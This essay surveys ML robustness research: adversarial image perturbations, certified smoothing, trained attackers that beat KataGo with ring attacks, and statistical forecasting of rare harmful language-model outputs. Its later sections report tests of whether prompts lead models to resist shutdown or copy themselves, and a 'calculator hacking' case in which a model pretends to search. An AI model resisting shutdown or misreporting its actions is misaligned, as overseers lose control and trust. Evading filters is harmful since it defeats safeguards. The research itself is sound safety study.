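In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture. They took a correctly classified picture, chose a wrong category, and adjusted the pixels to make that category more likely while keeping the total change small. For every network and every picture they studied, they found an altered version that people could hardly tell from the original. AlexNet, a photograph classifier, classified an altered picture of a bus and several other altered pictures as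 ostriches. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel value, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes to an image are much less harmful than changes chosen to cause errors. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made pictures of handwritten digits hardly readable, but the network still got 51% of them right. Chosen changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

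Different networks also shared some of these weaknesses. Szegedy and his co-workers trained two networks on separate halves of the digit collection and altered pictures to fool one of them. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the other network misclassified 43% of the pictures, compared with about 3% for random noise of the same size. A second network is therefore a better backup than Ariane 5's identical second unit, but its failures are far from independent of the first network's.

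Although a neural network is continuous, it can fail this way because it can be very steep. A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes another. For each layer, we can calculate the most it can stretch the difference between two inputs. Multiplying these limits gives a limit for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits between 2.75 and 11 for AlexNet's eight layers, and their product is about 793,000. This limit guarantees a small change in the network's output only for changes to the picture that are far too small to matter. The network may be much less steep than the limit, because the layers need not all stretch the same difference.

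### How random errors predict the nearest chosen error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* shows that a classifier's error rate under random noise roughly predicts the distance to the nearest error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) treat a picture with n pixel values as a point in n-dimensional space. The length of a change to the picture is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its pixel values.

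Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance d from the picture. We add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single normal quantity with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The noise causes an error when this part exceeds d, so the error rate μ is Φ(−d/σ). Solving for the distance gives

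d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This is the earlier formula for the probability of failure, with d/σ as the reliability index β.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the classifier makes errors on 0.1% of noisy copies, the nearest error is 3.1σ away. The noise has a typical length of σ√150,528, or about 388σ. Someone who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change about 125 times shorter than a typical random one. Cutting the error rate a thousandfold, to one in a million, moves the nearest error only to about 4.8σ.

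Real boundaries aren't flat, so the Google researchers tested the formula on several trained networks. They measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate on each picture and used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance they found was close to the formula's prediction. The biggest differences were in a network trained on adversarial inputs, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

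In one example, a network mistook a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time when noise was added to the image. The formula gave a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong category found an error at only 0.024. The frequency of one kind of error is evidently a poor guide to how close another kind may be.

Ford and colleagues show that, for pictures that already contain noise, the median distance to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate under noise. This limit holds for a boundary of any shape. A flat boundary reaches it, so a more elaborate boundary can't increase the median distance further without also reducing the error rate. The argument assumes that noise never changes the correct answer.

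### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used the same geometry to prove a safe distance. The method builds a "smoothed" classifier on top of an ordinary one. The smoothed classifier gives each picture the category that the ordinary classifier would choose most often across noisy copies of that picture. The method works in four steps.

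1. Train an ordinary classifier on pictures with normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.
2. Run it on 100 noisy copies of a new picture and take the most common answer as the candidate.
3. Run it on another 100,000 noisy copies, count how often it gives the candidate answer, and calculate a lower limit on the true frequency with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this limit is above one half, return the answer with a certified radius, the distance within which the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change. Otherwise, abstain.

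The certified radius is

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is a lower limit on the frequency of the most common answer and p_B an upper limit on the frequency of any other answer. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.73.

In practice, the researchers set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies give the answer "panda". The lower limit p_A is then about 0.897, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.63.

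The proof uses the worst ordinary classifier that would give the candidate answer at the observed frequency, p_A. Moving the picture a distance r moves all its noisy copies with it. The candidate's frequency falls fastest when the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. It then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For any other classifier with the same starting frequency, it falls no further than this. The method therefore works for a network of any size or design, without knowing how sharply the network's output changes with its input.

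The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all n noisy copies give the same answer, the lower limit on that answer's frequency is only 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence. The radius is then about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies, 3.8σ with 100,000 and 4.8σ with ten million. Running a flight program without failures brought similarly slow gains, because in both cases the testers have to rule out rare failures they have not yet seen.

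More noise also increases the radius, but it obscures the picture. In the 2019 experiments, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. Certification was also slow, taking 110 seconds per picture on a graphics card of the time. An attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to make the classifier abstain often, by moving pictures almost to the edge of their radius, where the vote can be nearly tied.

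### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large. The table compares the smoothing results of Cohen and colleagues with later results from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

| Method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
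|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

These distances are small. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value from black to white, or changing 1,000 values by 8 steps each on a 255-step scale. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each can move by less than one step.

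LipNeXt limits the steepness of the whole network to 1 by using layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. For a choice between two categories, the certified radius is the size of the network's score divided by this limit. A score of 10 would therefore guarantee a radius of 10, compared with about 0.00001 under AlexNet's limit of 793,000.

This restriction makes it harder for the network to learn. LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training, yet at radius 1 it certifies fewer pictures than smoothing did in 2019. In return, its certificates are certain. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing needs thousands of runs per picture and may wrongly certify up to 0.1% of pictures, an error rate they consider unacceptable where security is critical. For most uses, though, that error rate matters much less than LipNeXt's certified accuracy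 of only 22.4% at radius 1.

Smoothing has also improved. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (May 2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 and 72.3% ordinary accuracy. Many of the best results come from diffusion models, which remove noise from a picture before another network classifies it. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times as fast as those using diffusion models but certifies fewer ImageNet pictures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the amount of noise from picture to picture, so developers don't have to choose a single level that suits either small or large radii.

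### Accuracy under known attacks

Developers can also attack a classifier and count how many pictures it still gets right. The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which they generate adversarial inputs during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 networks trained this way from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack.

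On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the best of these networks classified 75.3% of images correctly when the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The 30 ImageNet networks averaged 46.7% against changes of up to 4 steps. These figures cover networks published up to 2024.

The defence makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures, much as extra strength makes an aircraft heavier. The CIFAR-10 network that performs best under attack gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same design.

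The 46.7% under attack and the lower certified figures come from tests that allow different changes, so the gap between them doesn't show that proofs are too cautious. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 picture by four steps produces a change of length about 6.1, far beyond the radii in the table. But a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change a single value completely, which the four-step limit forbids.

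A successful attack gives only an upper limit on a classifier's strength, as it does for a cipher. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested an ImageNet network that kept 48.4% accuracy under a common attack but only 42.4% under AutoAttack. A new attack might reduce that figure again, but no later attack can reduce the lower limit that a certificate gives.

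### Certificates for language models

Certificates are harder to extend to language models. Smoothing adds a little normally distributed noise to pixel values, which can change by small amounts, but words have no equally natural equivalent. Developers could measure distance by counting changed words, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. A language model also writes open-ended text, so somebody has to decide which answers count as the same.

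Narrower guarantees are possible. Suppose a filter checks prompts for harmful requests, and an attacker tries to get past it by adding up to 20 meaningless words at the end. The developers can have the filter check the full prompt and every version with 1 to 20 words cut from the end, and reject the prompt if it flags any of them. If the filter flags a harmful request without the added words, it will also catch that request with any ending of up to 20 words, because one of the versions it checks is the original request.

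This proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, but the method rejects more harmless prompts than the filter would alone. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes on the 21 versions are independent, the method will reject about 19% of harmless prompts. The mistakes would probably overlap a good deal, so the real figure should be lower. A more basic problem is that the proof doesn't cover attackers who rephrase the request or insert words in the middle.

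### Changes outside the radius and wrong answers inside it

Attackers can get around an image classifier's certificate in a similar way. Brightening a picture by 5% of the full range moves its pixel values a distance of about 19 from the original, though people would still recognize the object. A certificate with a radius of 1 doesn't cover this change, and classifiers do make errors on pictures with altered brightness or blur.

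Researchers can prove separate guarantees for some other changes. *CertMask* (2025) certifies ImageNet classifiers against square patches that cover 1% to 3% of a picture. An attacker can change the pixels inside a patch completely, so a patch over 1% of a 224-by-224 picture can change it by a length of up to about 39. Patches are a more realistic attack than tiny changes to every pixel, because someone could stick one on a real object. But a guarantee against patches doesn't cover changes in brightness either. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten leading CIFAR-10 networks, which suggests that robustness under one measure of distance carries over poorly to others.

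A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but checking them requires labels, which new pictures lack. If a classifier labels nearly all noisy copies of a panda picture "bear", smoothing will certify "bear" with a large radius. Robust networks may also sort pictures in ways people would not, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* indicates.

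Varshney argues that a large distance between an input and a classifier's boundary is a reasonable sign of a reliable answer only where there are many training examples. He calls the distance "fairly meaningless" where there are few or none, because the position of the boundary then depends mostly on assumptions built into the model. He recommends that a person examine any input with an unusual combination of features. A classifier could have a large certified radius on such an input and still be wrong.

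### Verdict on the six conditions

Researchers can measure the size of a change and the certified radius in the same unit, but that unit matches human ideas of similarity poorly. No change within the radius alters the classifier's answer. Beyond it, a larger change in the same direction may restore the correct answer, although allowing an attacker larger changes never makes him weaker. A network's output varies continuously with its input but can change extremely fast, and both smoothing and LipNeXt's layers put a known limit on that rate. A certificate needs no probability distribution for attacks, but certified accuracy predicts future results only if future pictures resemble the test pictures. The guarantee covers only changes within the radius, and an attacker can use another kind of change.

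Each certificate applies to one picture and one network, so the object tested is almost exactly the one in use. But every new picture needs its own certificate, and every old picture needs a new one after the network is retrained. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies greatly with the random seed used in training, so one network's results are a poor guide to those of another built in the same way.

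## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Image classifiers that match people at naming photographs still fail on slightly altered ones. A system far better than people at its task might be safer, because it has ability to spare. The board game Go is a good test of this idea because the best programs have been stronger than any human for years and Go players measure strength on a numerical scale. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

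### Elo ratings as a margin

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess, and Go players use it too. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss. The difference between two ratings, the lead, predicts the share of games the higher-rated player will win:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A rating lead of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, 200 gives 76%, 400 gives 91%, and 1,000 gives about 99.7%, or three losses in 1,000 games. If the opponent's rating is the load and the program's rating is its strength, the lead is a safety margin. It can't be turned into a safety factor, which is a ratio, because the rating scale has no true zero. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged.

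Many players never meet, so ratings compare them through chains of results. If A wins ten games against B for every loss, A is rated 400 points above B. If B does equally well against C, A is rated 800 points above C and should win 100 games against C for every loss. This assumes at least that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, so no set of ratings can describe it.

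KataGo, created by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Go programmers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) estimated KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with roughly 500 visits, compared with 3,845 for the top-rated human at the time. With that lead, KataGo would lose to the best human about once in 44 games. They reached the estimate through a chain of other programs and stated that it assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.

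### Training an opponent against KataGo

Wang and colleagues then trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers. The attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, the researchers moved it on to stronger versions and later let KataGo search more.

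The researchers' first attacker used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They then stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the attacker lost every game. The patch also created a weakness by forcing KataGo to make damaging moves in some positions where it should have passed.

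A second attacker, trained against the patched version, found a different weakness. KataGo misjudges the safety of large groups of its own stones that form a closed ring, and often defends them too late. Training this attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Its results against the original version show that it did not rely on the patch.

| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Attacker's win rate | Games |
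|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure is uncertain because it comes from only 50 games, but the true rate is probably between 58% and 84%. At ten million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Its estimates gave little warning of a loss. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered the estimate only one move before losing the ring.

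### An attacker that amateurs can beat

The attacker is bad at ordinary Go. The researchers let the public play against it on an online server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, himself a novice, also beat it.

The older program GNU Go ranks at 10 to 11 kyu on the same server, well above the attacker. The champion Lee Sedol is about 2,070 points above GNU Go by Wang and colleagues' figures, and KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best humans. KataGo's lead over the attacker should therefore exceed 2,000 points, and the attacker should win fewer than one game in 100,000. It won 97%, which by itself would put it about 620 points ahead of KataGo, so no single rating for the attacker can fit both results.

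People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The extra stones gave the bot a very large margin by ordinary standards, but it still misjudged rings.

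### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had begun the first in December 2022, when they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions containing rings. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

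Tseng and colleagues trained two new attackers against the December 2023 version. One used another ring, and the other used a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. The ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. The researchers then trained a third attacker, starting from an older one, that beat the May 2024 version with a larger ring. This additional training took 293 days on one graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 for that version of KataGo.

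For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, but not the next one. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The version from before the nine rounds won 66% of its games against the hardened one, a rating advantage of about 115 Elo points.

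The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board through small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain the program's trouble with large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch to roughly the level of top human players, but it also lost to ring attacks.

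The table gives the win rates of new attackers. The last column compares the attacker's total training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, with the compute used to train the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, gift attack | 91% | | | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring attack | | 65% | 27% | 13% |
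| KataGo, May 2024, ring attack | | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds, next attacker in the series | | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% | 4% | | 5% |
| Vision transformer, ring attack | | | 78% | 467% |

The attack on the vision transformer took considerable compute. Anyone with as much compute as the defender can train an equal program and expect to win half the games, so an attack is only surprising if it uses much less. The result is still useful because it shows that the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks.

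Tseng and colleagues propose the compute needed to train a successful attacker as one measure of a program's robustness. As with ciphers, the known attack that needs the least compute gives only an upper limit on robustness, because an undiscovered attack might need less.

### What more search bought

More search nearly stopped some attacks but did much less against the best attackers. The win rate of the separately trained attacker in the table fell from 81% to 4% when the hardened KataGo searched eight times as much. Wang and colleagues estimated that 50 times as much search adds about 830 rating points, so 16 times as much should add about 590. When the May 2024 version searched 16 times as much, the attacker's win rate fell from 75% to 56%, which is equivalent to only about 150 points. The comparison is rough because the estimate comes from an older network, but the extra search evidently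 helped much less against this attacker than it would against an ordinary opponent.

Search helps when KataGo can look far enough ahead to find the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits, and found that with 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight of them. But when the attacker had been trained against more search, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for a less trained attacker. In five other positions, from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

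### Where the matter stands

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) reported the same findings in the conference version of their paper. Their tests stop at the May 2024 network. KataGo's developers released a larger, stronger network that month, but the team didn't test it because doing so would have required changes to the team's software. KataGo's news page lists a new version of the program from April 2025 and a collection of extra networks. The newer networks may be harder to beat, but we can't tell from the published tests whether a newly trained attacker would fail against them.

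The defences did make attacks harder for people. According to the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine succeeded with the gift attack only when KataGo played without search, and he failed more than 20 times before one of the ring attacks worked at 512 visits. The larger ring was easier, and he used it to beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits after two failures.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so training may never correct them. They suggest training against a much wider variety of attacks, or letting the program keep learning while attackers study it. Neither has yet produced a Go program that withstands new attackers, though they found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute.

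They also argue that other AI systems will be harder to protect than Go programs, because Go programs are far better than people and an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs might instead be unusually vulnerable. The evidence from Go doesn't settle this, since nearly all of it concerns programs trained by self-play, but it does show that a program can be far better than human players without being robust.

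### Opponents who are not looking for the weakness

Defenders of these programs can argue that ordinary opponents never find such positions, and for most of KataGo's users this is a good argument. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it to analyse games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did. The Elo rating remains a useful guide for someone who wants a strong practice partner.

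Suppose an ordinary game has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a ring that KataGo misjudges. Somebody who plays 1,000 games would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. An opponent who knows about the weakness can try to produce such a ring in every game, so the rarity of these rings in ordinary play protects KataGo only while opponents don't know about the weakness or have no reason to use it.

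Keeping a program private doesn't guarantee that it is safe from these attacks. The attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without further training. People have also used ring attacks to beat FineArt, whose code is not public. Once someone has found a weakness in one program, others can try it against similar programs without access to their networks.

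### Verdict on the six conditions

Elo points are measurable, but they predict results well only against opponents who play in the usual way. Failure is not monotone in the opponent's strength, since KataGo can beat the world's best players and still lose to a program that novices can beat. It isn't continuous either, because a single stone can decide whether a group forms a closed ring, and small changes in the ring's shape can defeat a defence that worked before. Millions of recorded games show how ordinary opponents play but can't be used to estimate the probability of a new kind of attack. The margin holds against ordinary opponents but can disappear when one looks for a weakness. The tested program can match the one in use if both search equally far, but every newly trained version needs testing against new attackers as well as old ones.

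## Forecasting rare harmful outputs from limited tests

KataGo's blind spot seldom matters in ordinary games. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have rare failures, but people use them so much that even a very rare one will happen to somebody. According to Anthropic, developers may test a model on thousands of examples, while the released model may process billions of queries a day. Developers therefore need to estimate how often the model will fail in ways that never appeared in testing. Engineers have a similar problem when they build a dam to withstand a flood larger than any on record.

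### What 100,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer draws 100,000 queries at random from those that users send, and the model answers all of them harmlessly. If each query has a chance p of getting a harmful answer, the chance that n queries all get harmless answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100,000, this falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n.

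At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 30,000. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

The load here is the number of queries users send, and the strength is the average number of queries the model answers per failure, or 1/p. The clean tests support a strength of about 33,000 queries, but the load is a billion a day. If the number of users doubles, the load doubles even though the model hasn't changed. Testers of flight software face the same problem.

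### Estimating a 100-year flood

A 100-year flood is a flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. Engineers often have to estimate it from a few decades of records. If they recorded only whether the river had overflowed, 40 years without an overflow would show little more than that the annual chance of one was below about 7%. But they also have the river's peak height for each year, and extreme-value theory lets them use these heights to estimate larger floods.

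They start with the highest flow in each year. The theory's main result concerns the largest of many independent values drawn from the same distribution. As the number of values grows, the suitably rescaled maximum can settle into only three families of curves. The Fréchet family has a heavy upper tail, the Weibull family has a fixed upper limit, and the Gumbel family lies between them. For a Gumbel curve with location μ and scale s, the flow that the river exceeds on average once in T years is

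x_T = μ − s·ln(−ln(1 − 1/T))

If μ is 400 cubic metres a second and s is 100, the 10-year flood is 625, the 100-year flood is 860 and the 1,000-year flood is 1,091. Each tenfold increase in T adds about 230. A Fréchet curve might fit the same records nearly as well, and it would give a higher 1,000-year flood.

The calculation also assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities don't change over time. If new roads and roofs upstream send more rain into the river and raise μ to 500, a flow of 860 will occur about once every 37 years, rather than once every 100 years as estimated from the old records.

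### Fitting the tail of a language model's failures

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that a given query will produce a given behaviour, called the query's elicitation probability. This gets more information from each test, because it shows how close a query came to causing a failure even when it didn't cause one.

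Their method works as follows.

1. Collect test queries from the same distribution as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each one.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above each of them.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, and convert that score back into a probability.

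The line is straight if the upper tail falls exponentially, as a Gumbel curve's does. Jones and colleagues support this assumption with an analogy to how language models improve steadily with more training, and with the fit to their data. Neither proves that the line will stay straight.

In a simplified example with two points on the line, the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest has one in 10,000. Sampling one answer to each query would almost certainly reveal no failure. But −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold step, the riskiest of 100,000 queries will fail about one time in 60, and the riskiest of a million about one time in 15.

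Averaging over the whole fitted tail gives about 1.3 harmful answers per million queries, or 1,300 a day at a billion queries a day. Under the rule of three, the number could be as high as three million a day after 1,000 clean tests. But the 1,300 is an estimate, not an upper limit. If the riskiest test query had a one in 3,000 chance of producing a harmful answer instead of one in 10,000, the same calculation would give about 5,200 a day. This method gives the developer a much more informative figure than the rule of three, but the developer has to assume a shape for the tail as well as assuming that test queries resemble later ones.

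### The accuracy of the forecasts

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast risks in larger sets. For comparison, they made forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The table gives the average factor by which each forecast was too high or too low, calculated from the paper's average errors on a logarithmic scale.

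| Quantity forecast | Tail fit | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

The tail fit is better, but its average error was still a factor of 47, whereas aircraft makers predict a wing's breaking load to within a few percent. The forecasts improved with more test queries. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The tail fit also made fewer underestimates, which are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. It underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

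Most of these elicitation probabilities were for one fixed sentence containing harmful information. A model can convey the same information in many other sentences, so the researchers also sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In this smaller test, with up to 10,000 queries, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average factor of about 1.5.

They also tested whether instructions from a business customer could lead a model to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.15 on average, and about 1.5 where no set of instructions in the test had made the harmful choice the more likely one. However, a model's choice between two written options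 may not match what it does when it can act freely.

Another experiment tested whether the forecasts could predict which of two models would find the more effective harmful query on a fixed budget. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. The forecasts also tended to be too high, more so at longer range.

The paper's forecasts cover deployments up to about a thousand times larger than their test sets. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, which is like using a 40-year river record to estimate a 40-million-year flood.

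### Cheaper ways to measure small probabilities

A tail fit needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring them by repeated sampling means asking the same question thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise the 2025 paper's reliance on fixed sentences and offer a way to count all harmful answers with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for this by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half the altered model's answers are harmful, and each was 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate for the original model is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

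This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack. It also depends on a grader, usually another language model, to detect harmful answers. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true failure rate is one in 100,000, about ten in eleven flagged answers will be false alarms.

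Testing each request repeatedly exposed many failures that testing it once had missed. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but the worst of 25 paraphrases raised it to about one in five. A test of one phrasing therefore gives little information about another, although the spread over many phrasings may still be predictable. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their paraphrases to forecast the worst case among the remaining 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was easier than forecasting for new users,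 because the random split put versions of nearly every request in both groups.

Importance sampling can also be applied to the choice of queries. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which questions a model is likely to get wrong, samples those more often and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. The paper reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, plain sampling would need about 100 million questions for the same precision.

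In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They find the conditions that produce, for example, the worst 10% of results, then search within those conditions for the worst 10% again. Four such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. The method needs only a model's answers, and it produced estimates for excessively long or repetitive output with as few as 200 tests.

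However, Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts from a mathematical recipe instead of taking them from users, and the estimates changed substantially when they changed the recipe. They warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use. A precise calculation of flood risk based on invented rainfall would have the same limitation.

### Forecasts from real conversations

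In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used past conversations with an earlier OpenAI model to test a new one. They removed the earlier model's last reply from each conversation and had the new model write another. They then counted harmful or deceptive replies and compared the rates of such replies before and after release. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

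OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 for its forecasts. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the model's largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

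For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as simulation. Simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half. Developers care most about such changes, so this advantage matters, but it comes from a small number of categories.

Williams and colleagues also found evidence that misbehaviour rates are not stationary. The median variation during a single model's release was larger than the median change between one model and the next, which changes to the model's standing instructions may partly explain. They suggest using the most recent conversations, whereas an engineer studying a stable river would want the longest record available.

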